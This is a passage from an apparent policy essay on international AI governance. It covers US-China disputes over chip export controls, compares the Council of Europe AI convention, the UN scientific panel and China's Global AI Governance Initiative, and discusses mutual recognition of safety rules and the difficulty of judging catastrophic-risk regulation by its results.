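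China objected the next day. Xinhua's *China opposes U.S. Congress including negative China-related content in defense policy bill* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, who accused the United States of politicising and "weaponizing" trade and technology and asked it to honour what the two presidents had agreed. The statement does not mention backdoors. In July, too, Beijing had complained mainly about the threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Its public objections to the three bills are therefore wider than its regulators' objections to tracking, and removing the location check would not resolve them.

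Americans also disagree among themselves about export controls. Senate Democrats were pressing President Trump over his dealings with Xi as the two leaders met in September 2026, and Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes a continuing fight over the controls. Chips that could prove their location might one day help both countries verify a training limit. But Chinese negotiators will be much harder to persuade that location verification can serve them too after a law uses it to keep chips out of China.

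### Three designs for an international institution

Any shared control also needs an institution to look after it, and governments have put forward three quite different models.

| Design | Basis | Who takes part | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024 | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | The first ten signatories included the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel; Canada and Japan signed in February 2025 | Binding on states that ratify it |
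| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, created in August 2025 | Scientific evidence and open discussion | 40 experts on the panel; all UN members in the dialogue | None |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in October 2023 | Sovereignty, development and equality among states | Any state that supports it | None |

The Council of Europe's convention comes closest to writing the rights-protecting position into international law. It requires states to keep AI systems consistent with human rights throughout their life cycle, and it covers public authorities directly. For private companies, each state may either apply the convention's duties or take other measures to achieve the same goal. Countries that took no part in the negotiations, such as China, can join only by invitation, and every existing party must consent to the invitation.

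However, parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that those activities still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. Governments thus accepted a treaty about rights on condition that it left out much of their most intrusive work. A supporter can point out that older human rights treaties still apply. This is a good answer in most of Europe, where people can take their government to the European Court of Human Rights, but a weaker one in the United States, which is outside that court's jurisdiction.

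The UN's design requires much less agreement. Its panel members serve as individuals, and no more than two may have the same nationality. They summarise the evidence on non-military AI each year and may not prescribe policy. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. It had scheduled the first two meetings of the dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

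A panel of this kind suits the controls at the top of the list. Governments can accept a finding that a model would help an amateur make a pathogen without accepting one another's views on free speech. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, had already cooperated on an interim scientific report on AI safety in 2024. Bucknall and colleagues see such reports as a basis for agreement but warn that national interests could capture them. The panel also has no inspectors, so it can tell states how to recognize a dangerous training run but not whether one of them is conducting one.

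China's initiative holds that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". It opposes ideological blocs and the use of technological monopolies against other countries, which fairly clearly refers to American export controls. In 2024 China and Zambia founded a group at the UN to help poorer countries build AI expertise. The world AI organisation that China has proposed would be based in Shanghai.

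Many governments have reason to like China's approach, because they had no say in the Council of Europe's treaty and China does not require them to pass a test of their political system to take part. But the approach offers equality only between governments. A person whose own government uses AI to silence him gains no claim against that government from his country's equal standing at the UN. In the interview published by ISDP, Abram says he thinks China aims partly to shape global norms that suit the regime's security and limit constraints based on human rights. He also sees a sincere Chinese interest in AI ethics and much common ground, and he would like Europe to treat AI governance as a field for cooperation, as it has treated climate change.

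The United States and China have still supported each other's general statements on AI. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution in the UN General Assembly on safe and trustworthy AI, and that July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. The Assembly adopted both without a vote, and neither required states to open data centres to inspection or restrain their police.

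### Accepting different rules that achieve the same result

States could also give up the search for one architecture and judge one another by results. Turobov and colleagues argue for this because they found functional equivalence in policy documents. The four forums they studied prioritized the same ten themes, from the digital economy to gender equality, but pursued them by different means. To include more women, for example, the G20 encourages girls to study technical subjects, while the African Union promises to reduce bias in AI systems. The EU tackles biased AI through legal duties, while ASEAN favors voluntary standards and notices to users.

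This appeals to states with rival political systems because neither has to adopt the other's institutions. One country might license its largest AI developers, and another might require them to carry insurance and pay for any damage. If both approaches kept dangerous models off the market, neither country would have a reason to copy the other.

States that agree on themes may still disagree on results, though. Turobov and colleagues describe the African Union's claim to data sovereignty and the Asia-Pacific forum APEC's promotion of free data flows as rational responses to different economic needs. They may well be, but the first policy keeps data at home and the second moves it abroad, so the results will differ for a company that wants to send medical records across a border.

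Trade law shows what it takes for states to accept each other's safety rules. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety, an importing country must accept foreign safety measures that differ from its own if the exporting country objectively demonstrates that they achieve the importer's level of protection. The importer can check this claim by, for example, measuring bacteria in the meat.

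The EU uses a similar idea for personal data, which companies may send freely to countries whose protection is "essentially equivalent" to Europe's. Its highest court struck down two such arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020. In the second case, it objected that American law put too few limits on surveillance and gave Europeans no effective way to challenge it. The court ruled this way even though the United States, like the EU, has independent courts and a long tradition of individual rights. A European court would be unlikely to find it easier to accept China's restraints on the state as equivalent.

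It is hard to judge rules against catastrophic risks by their results. Suppose one country's rules leave a 1% chance of an AI disaster each year and another's leave 2%. The chance of getting through ten years without a disaster is about 90% in the first country and 82% in the second, so regulators would learn almost nothing from ten such years about which rules were safer. They would have to compare something they could observe sooner, such as how often each country's tests catch a model that the examiners have deliberately made dangerous.
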